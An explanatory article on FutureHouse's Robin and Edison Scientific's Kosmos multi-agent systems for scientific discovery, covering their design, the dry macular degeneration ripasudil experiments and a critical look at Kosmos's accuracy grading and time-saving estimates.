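# Robin and Kosmos: FutureHouse's multi-agent systems for automated scientific discovery

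## What Robin and Kosmos are and how they work

Robin and Kosmos are software systems that automate parts of scientific research. Each coordinates several programs built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and gives them different jobs, such as searching the literature, proposing hypotheses and analysing data. Robin, which appeared in May 2025, takes the name of a disease and returns a ranked list of drugs worth testing, then revises the list once people have run the tests. Kosmos, which appeared in November 2025, takes a dataset and a research question, works unattended for up to twelve hours, and returns written reports. Robin came from FutureHouse, a nonprofit laboratory in San Francisco, and Kosmos from Edison Scientific, a company spun out of FutureHouse.

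### FutureHouse and Edison Scientific

Sam Rodriques and Andrew White started FutureHouse in 2023 with philanthropic money, aiming to build what they call an "AI Scientist". White, a computational chemist at the University of Rochester, had early access to GPT-4 and had already built a language-model agent for science. Rodriques had studied the brain as a doctoral student and, according to MIT's *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI* (2025), came away thinking that even if people had all the information needed to explain the brain, nobody would have time to read it. In *Announcing Edison Scientific*, Rodriques and White (2025) recalled that they had initially expected to need ten years to build agents that could do research even semiautonomously.

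FutureHouse began with separate tools. PaperQA, from September 2024, finds and summarises scientific papers. When FutureHouse opened a public platform on 1 May 2025, it renamed this tool Crow and added Falcon, which reads more sources and writes longer reports, and Finch, which analyses data. Robin joins these three into one workflow. It doesn't use the platform's other two tools, Owl, which checks whether anyone has done a given experiment, and Phoenix, which plans chemistry. *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2025) reports that a small team went from the idea to a submitted paper in two and a half months.

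Edison Scientific launched on 5 November 2025, the same day as Kosmos. Rodriques and White said they started the company because of demand for the agents, which senior executives at six of the ten largest drug companies had asked about. They did not think philanthropic funds should pay for billing systems and customer support. Some of FutureHouse's staff moved to Edison, which also took over the platform. Rodriques and White continued to run both organisations "for the time being", and wrote that there were controls against self-dealing.

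FutureHouse still describes itself as a nonprofit building agents for biology and other complex sciences, but its flagship programme is now a postdoctoral fellowship that pairs early-career researchers with AI tools and academic advisers. Edison sells Kosmos to drug companies and announced a partnership with one, Incyte, in May 2026. Nearly all public information about how Robin and Kosmos work comes from these two organisations.

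### Agents, rollouts and judges

In this field, an agent is a language model that works in steps and can use tools. A common method is ReAct, short for "reasoning and acting". *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences* gives the example of a model that needs a compound's boiling point. The model identifies the missing information, queries a chemical database, and uses the result to plan its next step. It repeats this cycle until it reaches its goal. One complete run, from prompt to submitted answer, is called a rollout or trajectory. Because language models choose their words partly at random, two rollouts with the same prompt and data can differ.

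Finch follows this recipe with only two tools. One edits and runs a cell of a Jupyter notebook, a document that combines code and its output, and the other submits the final conclusion. Finch does everything else by writing code in an isolated software environment that FutureHouse preloaded with standard biology packages.

An LLM judge is simpler than an agent. It is a language model that reads two proposals and picks the better one. Robin's judge must return its answer in a fixed form that includes an analysis, its reasons, a winner and a loser.

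### Robin: from a disease name to a list of drugs

Robin's designers aimed it at drug repurposing, the search for new uses of existing drugs. In *Robin*, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) give dabrafenib, a cancer drug that blocks the enzyme BRAF, as a reason to think that reading the literature could reveal such uses. Researchers understood the drug's molecular action well by 2010. Its ability to protect hearing follows directly from that action, but researchers discovered it only ten years later, when a laboratory screened large numbers of compounds. If the literature contains other related facts that no one has connected, a system that reads widely might connect them sooner.

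A researcher starts Robin by entering a disease name. OpenAI's o4-mini, the model that writes Robin's questions and hypotheses, generates general questions about the disease, and Crow answers each with a short report. Crow can draw on papers, clinical trial reports and Open Targets, a database for finding drug targets. Using these reports, o4-mini proposes ten mechanisms that might cause the disease, each with an assay, a laboratory test on cultured cells that would show whether a drug affects the mechanism. Crow then evaluates each assay in writing, covering how central the mechanism is to the disease, who has used the test before and where the test is weak. The judge, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compares the evaluations in pairs, and the winning assay sets the experimental strategy for the remaining steps.

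FutureHouse tried Robin on dry age-related macular degeneration (dry AMD), a common cause of irreversible sight loss. Robin drew on 151 papers to identify treatment strategies. The top-ranked strategy was to boost phagocytosis by the retinal pigment epithelium (RPE), whose cells engulf and clear debris shed by the eye's light-sensing cells.

That first ranking matters a lot because it cuts ten mechanisms to one before Robin considers any drugs. The criteria in the judge's prompt are biological relevance, simplicity and a quick readout. A mechanism that cultured cells reproduce badly, or only after months, will therefore tend to rank low, however important it is in patients.

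The second half repeats the pattern with drugs. o4-mini writes a new set of questions, half about existing treatments and half about the biology, and Crow searches again (about 400 papers for dry AMD). o4-mini then uses the results to propose 30 candidates, under instructions to choose compounds that a laboratory can buy. Falcon writes a long report on each candidate, covering its history, mechanism, expected effect in the chosen assay, and drawbacks, and the judge ranks the 30 reports.

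People then review the ranking, choose which drugs to test and run the experiment. Robin supplies an outline of the experiment, but not a protocol that someone could follow at the bench. The researchers upload the results with a prompt naming the kind of analysis they want Finch to do. Robin draws conclusions from Finch's output, can suggest a follow-up experiment, and uses the new results to generate another list of candidates. In the dry AMD work, the second list included ripasudil, an existing glaucoma drug that FutureHouse later announced as Robin's discovery. This cycle, usually called "lab in the loop", ends when a human is satisfied with a candidate.

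Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o4-mini date from the first half of 2025 and are several generations old as of December 2026. Robin's results show what its workflow could do with those models, and the same workflow might do better with newer ones.

### How the tournament works

Robin's judge never gives a proposal a mark. It only picks winners, and Robin turns the wins and losses into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry-Luce model, a standard statistical method for paired comparisons. The model assigns each proposal *i* a positive number s_i, its strength, and assumes that

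P(i beats j) = s_i / (s_i + s_j)

A proposal of strength 3 should thus beat a proposal of strength 1 in three out of four comparisons. Fitting the model means finding the strengths that make the actual results most probable. The proposals are then sorted by strength.

There are n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs of n proposals, so the ten assays make 45. Robin compares every pair for up to 25 proposals, which make 300 pairs. Thirty drugs make 435 pairs, so Robin draws 300 of them at random, and each drug is compared with about 20 of the other 29 on average. When every pair is compared, sorting by fitted strength gives the same order as counting wins. The formula is needed for a random sample because one drug may happen to be compared with weaker drugs than another, and the fitted strengths correct for that.

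Ghareeb and colleagues based the judge's instructions on expert preferences. They asked experts in the field to compare pairs of Robin's drug proposals, then gave the results to a third model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, which wrote the instructions. These put supporting evidence first and give high priority to safety. Novelty comes last of five criteria, and the judge must not favor it at the expense of strong evidence. A drug with a long clinical record starts with an advantage, which suits a search for repurposing candidates but would hold back a more speculative idea.

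On average, 7.25 of the judge's top ten proposals were also in the experts' top ten, while picking ten at random from the 30 would give about 3.3. When shown the same pair of proposals again, the judge made the same choice 88% of the time, compared with 61% for the experts.

The experts' figure is more striking, since chance would give 50%. Their judgements were an inconsistent standard for tuning a judge, and even a consistent judge can be wrong about which drug will work. Ghareeb and colleagues also do not describe holding back any expert comparisons for the test. If Gemini had already seen the comparisons that made up the experts' top ten, that would explain some of the agreement. The researchers suggest that closer alignment with human scientific judgement would help Robin produce good hypotheses more reliably.

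### Ten analyses of the same data

There is rarely a single correct way to analyze biological data. In flow cytometry, which was used in the dry AMD tests, an instrument measures the light from thousands of cells one at a time, and the analyst draws boundaries, called gates, to separate single living cells from debris, clumps and dead cells. Competent analysts draw gates differently, and their choices can change the conclusion. The same is true of the filters used in RNA sequencing, which measures how active each gene is. Finch's analyses also vary from one rollout to the next.

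Robin can therefore launch ten Finch rollouts on the same data and combine the results. For the RNA sequencing experiment, Ghareeb and colleagues looked for genes that Finch flagged as significantly more or less active in more than half of eight rollouts. A gene flagged in only one rollout probably reflects an unusual choice of filter.

Running the analysis ten times guards against accidents in a single run, but much less against errors that all the runs share. The runs have a lot in common, including the expert-written prompt, so they are closer to one analyst carefully repeating the work than to ten independent analysts. The prompt for the flow cytometry analysis is several paragraphs long. It names the control sample to use for setting the gates, recommends polygon-shaped gates, and suggests Dunnett's test, which compares several treatments with one control. Ghareeb and colleagues concede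 that Finch relies heavily on experts to write such prompts.

### An agent that became a script

In the version of Robin that produced the dry AMD results, a language model decided which tool to call next. Ghareeb and colleagues noticed that it almost always called the tools in the same order, so they replaced it with a notebook that runs the steps in a fixed sequence, which is more stable and easier to use.

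The word "autonomous" needs qualifying when applied to Robin. Its language models supply the content of each step, including the questions, mechanisms, drugs and verdicts, but FutureHouse's staff wrote the fixed research plan. An earlier freedom to depart from that plan seems to have made little difference. FutureHouse released the notebook containing the plan under an open-source licence, so anyone can read it, but running it requires a FutureHouse access key for Crow and Falcon, according to the *Robin* entry in ecosyste.ms, a software index.

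### Kosmos: cycles around a shared record

Robin's fixed sequence suits one kind of problem. In *Kosmos*, the technical report on the later system, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) named two weaknesses in Robin: it was mainly tailored to developing therapies, and its agents shared little context.

A language model can take into account only a limited amount of text at once, called its context, and a long investigation produces far more text than that. Rodriques and Hinks (2025) wrote in the launch announcement, *Kosmos*, that earlier systems could take only a certain number of steps before reaching this limit, which capped the complexity of what they could discover. An agent that cannot see what the others have found may also repeat their work or drift from the question.

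Kosmos deals with this by storing findings outside any single agent, in what its designers call a structured world model. A scientist supplies a research objective and a dataset, and Kosmos then works in cycles. In each cycle, it runs up to ten tasks in parallel, assigning each to a new instance of either a data-analysis agent from the same line as Finch or a literature agent from the same line as Crow. When the tasks finish, Kosmos adds summaries of the results to the world model, then queries it to propose the next batch.

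A run on ageing mouse brains shows how one task leads to another. An analysis found that a gene called *Atp10a* was more active in a vulnerable region of the cortex than in a resilient one. A literature search identified what the gene does. Later analyses showed that its activity fell with age, and further tasks checked whether related genes made up for the loss.

The cycles continue until the system judges that it has met the objective. A run can take up to 12 hours. A typical full run has 20 cycles, the depth at which Mitchener and colleagues measured performance, though they let one run go to 35. At the end, Kosmos writes three or four reports. Every statement in them links either to a paper or to the notebook that contains the analysis, so a reader can check where it came from. The statements can still be wrong, and outside scientists judged 79.4% of a sample accurate.

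An average Kosmos run includes 166 data-analysis rollouts, which execute a total of 42,000 lines of code, and 36 literature rollouts, which read a total of 1,500 papers. Each analysis averages only about 250 lines and each literature search about 40 papers, so the scale comes from the number of rollouts. Mitchener and colleagues report that Kosmos executes 9.8 times as much code as Robin.

The two systems also differ in where their data come from. Each cycle of Robin includes laboratory experiments that produce new measurements, while Kosmos keeps analyzing the dataset it received at the start. Its new cycles add papers and analyses but no experiments, and the more tests anyone runs on one dataset, the more patterns will look significant by chance. Rodriques and Hinks reported from experience that Kosmos is more likely to pursue spurious correlations the longer it runs. They suspected that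 the value of a run would start to fall at some depth.

### How much of the design is public

FutureHouse published Robin's prompts, model names and workflow code. The Kosmos report is much less open. Its main text and methods do not name the underlying language models or explain what an entry in the world model looks like, how Kosmos uses the world model to choose its next tasks, or what happens when a new result contradicts an old one. Mitchener and colleagues released scripts for data analysis and for the report's figures.

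The question about contradictions matters because later tasks start from summaries of earlier ones, so a mistaken summary could misdirect much of a run. Outsiders cannot tell what the system does to catch such mistakes.

The meaning of "world model" has also shifted between accounts of Kosmos. In AI research, the term usually means a model that predicts the effects of actions. *How We Built Kosmos* (White, Skarlinski and colleagues, 2026) uses it in that sense and says that Kosmos's world model consists of the agent's predictions about the outcome of an experiment. The 2025 report describes a shared record that agents' results update and that new tasks come from. The record doesn't need to predict anything for the cycle to work as the report describes it, and this simpler description fits the published evidence better.

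### Technical limits

Mitchener and colleagues list several limits of Kosmos. It can handle datasets of up to about 5 gigabytes. It does poorly with raw data such as images or unprocessed sequencing files, so someone has to clean and label the data first. In preliminary runs for three of the case studies, different data preparation led to different findings. Kosmos cannot fetch public datasets by itself to check a result. The direction of its research depends on how the scientist words the objective, and separate runs on the same objective may not make the same discoveries.

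Scientists cannot steer the 2025 Kosmos system once a run has started. If they see it heading in the wrong direction at cycle 5, they have to wait for the run to finish or start again. Rodriques and Hinks said they often ran Kosmos several times on the same objective to sample the directions it might take. They compared Kosmos, which cost $200 per run at launch, to a reagent kit to be used on valuable targets as needed.

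Edison has since rebuilt Kosmos. White and colleagues now call the 2025 system "Legacy Kosmos" and recall that a question about taking two allergy tablets in one day could lead it to build an elaborate model of how the body processes the drug. Its replacement is a single persistent agent that writes its own code, calls on other agents when needed, and takes feedback while it works, which the legacy system did not allow. The 2025 report's measurements, including its accuracy figure, come from the legacy system.

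## The laboratory test: Robin and dry macular degeneration

Robin has proposed drugs for eleven diseases, but FutureHouse has published laboratory results for only one, dry AMD. In two rounds of tests on cultured eye cells, two drugs that block the same enzyme made the cells engulf more material. FutureHouse's main result was for one of them, the glaucoma drug ripasudil. Its effect is probably much smaller than FutureHouse first reported, and other researchers had already found it with a related drug. The new part seems to be the proposal to use ripasudil against dry AMD.

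### Why phagocytosis might matter

People use the macula, the central part of the retina, to read and recognise faces. Age-related macular degeneration (AMD) affects about 196 million people, and about 90% of cases are dry, according to *Retinal Pigment Epithelium Phagocytosis and Retinal Degenerative Diseases* (2025). In the wet form, abnormal blood vessels grow beneath the retina, and doctors can inject drugs that block their growth. In the dry form, the retinal pigment epithelium (RPE) wastes away along with the light-sensing cells that depend on it, and there are few treatments.

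Each light-sensing cell keeps adding membrane to one end of its outer segment, the part that catches light, and sheds the worn tip at the other end. The RPE engulfs and digests these tips every day. In rats with a mutation that disables MerTK, a receptor the RPE needs for engulfing, debris piles up and the light-sensing cells die (Mao and Finnemann, 2021, *Acute RhoA/Rho Kinase Inhibition Is Sufficient to Restore Phagocytic Capacity*). Mutations in the human version of the gene can cause retinitis pigmentosa, an inherited disease that destroys sight.

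The link to dry AMD is weaker. RPE cells from AMD patients engulf less debris than cells from healthy people of the same age, but this could be a cause or a result of the disease. Engulfing more debris may also not help if the cells can't digest it. Half-digested debris forms lipofuscin, a residue that appears to harm the RPE. Robin's premise was reasonable but unproven, and an experiment that only measures uptake could not prove it.

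### The first round

Ghareeb and colleagues tested the top five of Robin's 30 drug candidates in the laboratory. These were exendin-4, a diabetes drug; fingolimod, a multiple sclerosis drug; MFGE8, a protein that helps RPE cells bind debris; Y-27632, a research compound that blocks the enzyme Rho kinase (ROCK); and a combination of AICAR and TUDCA.

MFGE8 was a fairly safe prediction, since the researchers also used it as their positive control, a treatment they expected to work. It is also uncertain whether they tested five candidates in this round. Rodriques and colleagues wrote in their launch post that they tested ten. The preprint's list of doses covers 20 treatments, counting AICAR and TUDCA as one, which fits two rounds of ten better than one of five and one of ten.

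The researchers used ARPE-19 cells, a standard line of human RPE cells. They grew the cells to cover the bottom of each well, then left them for a week to mature. They added a drug, waited an hour, added pHrodo beads and waited three more hours. The beads fluoresce only in acid, so they light up once a cell has swallowed them and moved them into its lysosomes, where it digests waste. The researchers measured this light by flow cytometry. A drug's score is the average brightness of cells treated with it relative to that of cells given only DMSO, the solvent.

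Y-27632 was the hit. Finch found that it increased phagocytosis, and a human analysis of the same data agreed.

A cell engulfs debris by building a cup of actin filaments around it. ROCK instead promotes tight bundles of actin that make the cell contract, so blocking ROCK may make the cup easier to form. Mao and Finnemann had tested this with Y-27632 on rat RPE cells, using outer segments from pig eyes as the debris. In normal cells deprived of the protein that activates MerTK, the drug raised the share of debris with an actin cup beneath it from 13% to 75%, and the cells took in about six times as much debris. In cells without MerTK, uptake rose 2.6-fold.

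Those cells had a specific fault, however. In normal cells with the signal intact, Y-27632 did not affect cup formation. *A ROCK Inhibitor Promotes Graft Survival during Transplantation of iPS-Cell-Derived Retinal Cells* (2021) also reports that human RPE cells grown from stem cells took up no more outer segments over 24 hours with Y-27632 than without it. The drug may speed up engulfing without changing the total after a day, or it may help only cells that engulf poorly. Either way, its value in dry AMD would depend on what is wrong with patients' cells, which ARPE-19 cells can't show.

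Robin had suggested using fluorescently labelled outer segments, but the researchers used beads made from the bacterium *E. coli* because they were available. RPE cells recognise outer segments through particular surface signals and receptors, including MerTK, and bacterial particles may enter the cells by other routes. A drug that increases the uptake of beads may therefore not increase the uptake of outer segments as much.

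### ABCA1 and the sequencing experiment

Robin next recommended RNA sequencing of cells treated with Y-27632, to see which genes changed in activity. The researchers repeated the phagocytosis experiment, and Finch compared treated with untreated cells across six samples. The gene *ABCA1* was three times as active in the treated cells, with a p-value of 2.13 × 10⁻⁸³ after adjustment for testing thousands of genes. *ABCA1* carries the instructions for a pump that moves cholesterol and other lipids out of cells. Ghareeb and colleagues suggest it as a possible drug target, partly because researchers have linked ABCA4, a pump from the same family, to macular degeneration.

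A p-value that small rules out chance for practical purposes, but it doesn't establish cause. The extra *ABCA1* activity might help cells clear what they swallow, or cells might turn the gene up because they have swallowed more. Ghareeb and colleagues acknowledge that any treatment that increases phagocytosis might produce the same changes. Blocking *ABCA1* and measuring uptake again would help settle this, but they report no such experiment.

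The preprint's abstract also presents the sequencing as a way to explain how ripasudil works, although the sequenced cells had received Y-27632. Both drugs block ROCK, so they probably share some effects. But Halász and Townes-Anderson (2016), in *ROCK inhibitors in ocular disease*, warn that Y-27632 and fasudil, the parent compound of ripasudil, also inhibit other enzymes, so at high concentrations researchers can't always tell which effects come from blocking ROCK.

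### Ripasudil: 7.5-fold or 1.75-fold?

Robin used the first results to propose more drugs, and the researchers tested ten. Ripasudil performed best. Japan approved it in 2014 as eye drops for glaucoma, according to *Rho/ROCK Pathway as a Therapeutic Target in Multiple Diseases* (2025). Once Y-27632 had worked, looking for a ROCK inhibitor already used in people's eyes was a sensible but small step.

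Finch calculated that ripasudil increased phagocytosis 7.5-fold over the DMSO control, but a human scientist who analysed the same data got 1.75-fold. Ghareeb and colleagues gave the lower figure in parentheses and did not discuss the difference.

Finch generally used a clustering program to find the main cell population, then set the remaining gates from plots. The researchers wrote that the human analysis was similar, except that it also used cells without beads to remove background light.

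Whether that step could explain the gap depends on how the scientist did it. Suppose treated cells have average brightness T and control cells C. Subtracting the same background b from both changes the ratio from T/C to (T − b)/(C − b), which is larger whenever T is greater than C. The scientist's figure would then have been higher than Finch's, but it was lower.

According to a figure caption, however, the scientist gated the background out, which suggests excluding cells no brighter than those without beads. That could lower the ratio a lot. If, hypothetically, 10% of control cells and 75% of treated cells contained beads, and all cells with beads were equally bright, the average brightness over all cells would rise 7.5-fold, but the average over cells with beads would not change. This might have happened, but Ghareeb and colleagues call the background minimal and do not suggest that removing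 it changed the result. They also don't say whether the 7.5 came from one Finch rollout or from several that agreed.

Clinical Laboratory International's *Co-Scientist and Robin AI agents deliver validated leukaemia and eye disease drug* (2026) reports that the version of the paper later published in *Nature* gives a 1.89-fold increase for ripasudil. *Put the Lab in the Loop*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, attributes that figure to Robin and gives 1.75 for the human analysis, as before. Neither article explains the change from 7.5. The two lower figures are close enough to suggest that ripasudil increases bead uptake by a little under a factor of two, and that Finch's first figure was an artefact of its analysis. Without the human analysis, readers of the preprint would have had little reason to doubt Finch's figure.

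### Unequal doses

It is also unclear whether ripasudil is better than Y-27632, because their doses weren't matched. The researchers used the highest dose they found in the literature for each drug, which was 100 micromolar for ripasudil and 20 micromolar for Y-27632. Ripasudil is also more potent. Halász and Townes-Anderson report that 0.051 micromolar of ripasudil halves the activity of one form of ROCK in a test without cells, compared with 0.14 micromolar of Y-27632. By that measure, the ripasudil dose was about 2,000 times the halving concentration and the Y-27632 dose about 140 times.

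Living cells usually need more drug than isolated enzymes do, but a difference this large could account for ripasudil's lead and makes effects on other enzymes more likely. *RPE With ROCK-Mediated Epithelial-Mesenchymal Transition as a Key Contributor of Subretinal Fibrosis* (2026) describes changes in the shape and adhesion of human RPE cells at only 3 micromolar ripasudil.

Ghareeb and colleagues agree that a definitive comparison would need other doses and longer incubation. Even so, they cite ripasudil's "initial superior performance" as a demonstration that Robin refines its hypotheses through feedback. An unsettled comparison can't show that. The second round was still useful, because it found a drug that would be easier to bring to patients.

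### What people did

The preprint's methods show a more mixed division of labour between people and AI than Rodriques and colleagues described. They wrote that people carried out the physical experiments, "but the intellectual framework was entirely AI-driven".

| Stage | Robin | People |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Question | Proposed and ranked mechanisms | Chose dry AMD |
| Assay | Suggested a phagocytosis test, with patient-derived or ARPE-19 cells | Chose ARPE-19 cells, replaced outer segments with beads, worked out the protocol |
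| Drugs | Proposed and ranked candidates | Decided how many to test and set the doses |
| Experiments | Suggested RNA sequencing | Did all the bench work |
| Analysis | Gated cells, compared gene activity, ran statistics, made plots | Wrote Finch's prompts, aligned the sequencing reads to the genome, checked the results, formatted the figures |
| Paper | Supplied the analysis for the main figures | Wrote the manuscript |

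Some entries on the right are routine, such as aligning the reads. Others are scientific judgements that people made and that affected what the experiment could find. Replacing outer segments with beads changed what the assay measured, and the choice of doses may have decided which drug ranked first.

Robin still contributed substantially by choosing the mechanism, naming the drugs and doing most of the first-pass analysis. According to Clinical Laboratory International, the *Nature* paper estimates that Robin cuts the "cognitive labour" of a discovery cycle from 872–937 human hours to under two. A large saving is believable, because people take weeks to read hundreds of papers. But much of the judgement in the right-hand column is also cognitive labour, and a figure of under two hours can hardly include all of it.

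### How new was the idea?

The preprint's abstract says that Robin identified a "novel treatment" for dry AMD. Critics soon pointed to earlier work on ROCK inhibitors and AMD. Tran's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness* reports that the preprint prompted Konrad Kording, a neuroscientist at the University of Pennsylvania, to search online for earlier versions of the idea. Kording said the system's value "rises and falls" with whether the idea was new, and he thought anyone in the field would have recognised the hypothesis as meaningful. He found the tools interesting but was sceptical that Robin had fully automated discovery.

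FutureHouse replied that, to its knowledge, no other group had proposed ROCK inhibitors for dry AMD, and that people would have found it very hard to reach the idea without the agents. White welcomed complaints that the idea was obvious in retrospect, because they meant people believed it. He told Tran that everyone could debate how obvious it was, but that in the end it would help patients.

The dispute conflates three claims: that Robin found a new effect of a drug, that it found a new use for a known effect, and that it found a new treatment.

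ROCK inhibitors were known to be able to increase phagocytosis before Robin proposed them. Mao and Finnemann had shown this in RPE cells four years earlier, and *Rho-Associated Protein Kinase Inhibitor Treatment Promotes Proliferation and Phagocytosis* (2020) reports that Y-27632 increased the uptake of fluorescent beads in cells from the eye's drainage tissue. When Ghareeb and colleagues traced why Robin had picked Y-27632, they found a single paper in its literature search that described the drug's effect on human RPE cells that engulfed poorly. The paper they cite, a 2023 review of phagocytosis and autophagy in AMD, already covered both the drug's effect and the disease, so Robin had less to synthesise than the preprint suggests. The ripasudil measurement may be new, but the result is what one would expect from another ROCK inhibitor.

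The claim to a new use is stronger. Two reviews deal with ROCK inhibitors and AMD. Halász and Townes-Anderson discuss new blood vessels, inflammation and scarring, which are features of the wet form. *Rho-Kinase/ROCK as a Potential Drug Target for Vitreoretinal Diseases* (Yamaguchi, Nakao and colleagues, 2017) has a section on AMD that covers much the same topics and does not mention phagocytosis. Mao and Finnemann studied phagocytosis, but in cells with the MerTK fault found in some inherited disease. None of these works proposes treating dry AMD by using a ROCK inhibitor to increase phagocytosis.

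The wider strategy is older, though. In *A Human Retinal Pigment Epithelium-Based Screening Platform*, Schreiter, Vafia and colleagues (2020) argued that increasing phagocytosis might help in many retinal diseases, and listed AMD among those in which phagocytosis is impaired. They screened 1,600 known drugs on RPE cells grown from human stem cells, using real outer segments. Two drugs passed the first round of confirmation, and they pursued one, the antibiotic ramoplanin. Robin's novelty is therefore narrow. It matched a known kind of drug to a known strategy for a disease where, as far as anyone has shown, nobody had suggested it. According to Clinical Laboratory International's summary of a commentary in *Nature*, Olivier Elemento of Weill Cornell Medicine similarly observed that the hypotheses largely recombine facts already in the literature. Drug repurposing usually involves such recombination,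 and FutureHouse designed Robin to do it.

Robin's output is a poor guide to whether a treatment is new. Robin is instructed to propose compounds that nobody has tested for the target disease, but it ranked ripasudil third for glaucoma eleven years after Japan approved the drug for that use.

Nobody has shown that ripasudil treats dry AMD. Its record as an eye drop would let a trial start sooner, and Yamaguchi and colleagues cite evidence that it reaches the retina in rabbits. That evidence doesn't show that drops could keep enough of it there to increase phagocytosis in people. Treatment for dry AMD might also have to continue for many years, and long-term use of ripasudil can cause side effects. In a one-year glaucoma study that Halász and Townes-Anderson describe, 20% of patients developed allergic inflammation of the eyelids and 17% developed conjunctivitis, and some dropped out.

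### The *Nature* version and what has followed

*Nature* published the work on 19 May 2026, a year after the preprint. By then, the official language had become more cautious. Nature Asia's press release, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), refers to "potential treatments" that still need preclinical tests and clinical trials, and says that a scientist would always be in the loop. FutureHouse had already told Tran in 2025 that the result was promising but not yet a "move-37" moment, meaning a bold, original leap by an AI.

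The new version also added experiments, and Rodriques and colleagues reported validation in primary human RPE stem cells in an update to their post. These cells come directly from human tissue, which partly answers the objection that ARPE-19 is a laboratory line, although they are also grown in a dish.

The update also highlights KL001, an experimental compound that acts on the body clock. Robin proposed that it could increase phagocytosis by shifting the cells' daily rhythm. This is somewhat plausible, because the RPE does most of its engulfing in a burst soon after light appears. According to Rodriques and colleagues, nobody had proposed this mechanism before, used KL001 in humans or suggested it for AMD. If so, the idea is more original than ripasudil but further from use in patients, since KL001 has no clinical safety record. The 2025 preprint already listed KL001 at a dose of 50 micromolar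 but reported no result.

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published animal study, clinical trial or outside replication of Robin's phagocytosis result. Researchers are still studying ripasudil for other retinal problems. *Liposome Encapsulation Enhances Ripasudil Therapeutic Efficacy Against Proliferative Vitreoretinal Diseases* (2025) reports that ripasudil packed in tiny fatty capsules reduced scarring, a complication of wet AMD, in an animal model of advanced AMD. The capsules were necessary because ripasudil is unstable in the eye and small-molecule drugs clear from it quickly. Anyone who tries ripasudil in dry AMD will face the same problems. Choosing an animal model will also be hard, because no single mouse model fully reproduces the human disease, as *Generation of dual mouse models of retinal degeneration* (2026) notes.

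## Expert grading and case studies: the evidence for Kosmos

FutureHouse tested Robin's proposals on living cells, whereas the published evidence for Kosmos consists of expert grades for statements from its reports, research groups' estimates of how long the same work would have taken them, and seven discoveries described by Mitchener and colleagues. The graders judged about four in five statements accurate, but only 58% of those that interpreted results. The claim that one run does six months of research has weaker support. The discoveries show that Kosmos can run competent analyses and sometimes suggest something new, but not how often it does so.

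### Grading 102 statements

Mitchener and colleagues took 102 statements from three Kosmos reports they considered representative. Each statement gave the result of a data analysis, came from the literature, or interpreted results. Expert scientists marked each as supported or refuted, without seeing Kosmos's code or the papers it had cited.

For a data-analysis statement, the grader analysed the same dataset from scratch and checked whether the central idea held. For a literature statement, the grader searched for papers. For an interpretation, the grader assumed the underlying results were correct and judged only whether the conclusion reasonably followed from them.

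| Type of statement | Accurate | Counts that fit | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data analysis | 85.5% | 47 of 55 | 74–92% |
| Literature | 82.1% | 23 of 28 | 64–92% |
| Interpretation | 57.9% | 11 of 19 | 36–77% |
| All | 79.4% | 81 of 102 | 71–86% |

The counts are inferred from the percentages, but no other whole numbers add up to 102 and give all four figures. The intervals come from a standard formula (Wilson's) that treats the statements as independent, which is optimistic because statements from one report share a dataset. With only 19 interpretations, the true rate could be anywhere from about a third to three quarters. The gap between interpretation and data analysis is still probably real, because chance alone would produce one that large only about 2% of the time.

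Two of the refuted statements, both from a study of mouse brains, show different kinds of error. In one, Kosmos reported a strong correlation between a type of fat and carnosine, a small molecule found in the brain. The grader found that Kosmos had apparently mixed up the values for some of the mice, and that the real correlation was weak and not significant. In the other, Kosmos interpreted a small difference in the same type of fat, whose share was 31.0% in cooled mice and 30.0% in warm ones, as part of how the brain adapts to cold. The grader doubted that such a small difference meant anything, especially as the untreated mice fell in between.

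Some of the grading rules favoured Kosmos. If a grader answered "unsure" because of the wording, the researchers clarified the statement and asked again, which is help an ordinary user doesn't get. Graders also scored interpretations on the assumption that the results were right, although about one in seven data-analysis statements failed. But a literature statement counted as refuted if the grader found no support for it, so some "refuted" statements may be true.

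Each account of a discovery in Kosmos's output contains about 25 claims. At the overall rate, about five of them would be wrong, or 15 to 20 in a run that produces three or four accounts. A wrong correlation in a supporting paragraph may do little harm, but a wrong interpretation can invalidate the discovery.

Edison has described the result more loosely. Rodriques and Hinks wrote that 79.4% of Kosmos's "conclusions" were accurate, and Edison Scientific's *Accelerating science at scale* refers to "80% reproducibility". Only the data-analysis statements were tested for reproducibility. The 57.9% figure is probably the better guide to the accuracy of conclusions.

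### Six months of work?

Mitchener and colleagues give two estimates of how much human work a run replaces. The first is a count. They took the 1,500 papers and 166 data-analysis notebooks of an average run, and assumed that an expert needs 15 minutes to read a paper and two hours to complete a notebook:

1,500 × 0.25 hours + 166 × 2 hours = 375 + 332 = 707 hours

At 174 working hours a month, that makes 4.1 months.

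This figure measures the volume of work, counting every paper and notebook in full, including those that led nowhere. Each account of a discovery draws on eight or nine rollouts, so even four accounts use at most 36 of the roughly 200 rollouts in a run. Scientists follow dead ends too, but an expert would probably skip many of these analyses and would not read 1,500 papers in full.

The total also depends heavily on the assumed times. At five minutes a paper and one hour a notebook, it falls to 291 hours, or 1.7 months. Rodriques and Hinks justified assuming two hours a notebook by citing METR, an organisation that measures the length of software tasks AI agents can complete. Agents' performance in another field doesn't show how long a scientist would need for these notebooks.

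The second estimate comes from a survey of seven research groups that had supplied Kosmos with objectives. On average, they judged that the findings of a 20-cycle run would have taken them 6.14 months, with a standard deviation of 2.49. Mitchener and colleagues call this much higher than their count of 4.1 months. But with only seven answers, the 95% confidence interval for the average is about 3.8 to 8.4 months, which includes 4.1.

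In the survey, Mitchener and colleagues asked for elapsed calendar time. Six calendar months can include far less than six months of work, because researchers also teach, wait for colleagues and run other projects. They also asked how many full-time staff would be involved, but don't explain whether they adjusted for the answers. The groups were also collaborators. All ten people credited in the technical report with scientifically evaluating Kosmos's output are co-authors, including Hinks of Edison.

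Rodriques and Hinks called human estimates of time saved "intrinsically suspect" and said the six-month figure had shocked them. To support it, they pointed to three discoveries that people had made before Kosmos did, each of which had taken about four months. They acknowledged that they didn't know how much of that time the scientists had spent on each discovery.

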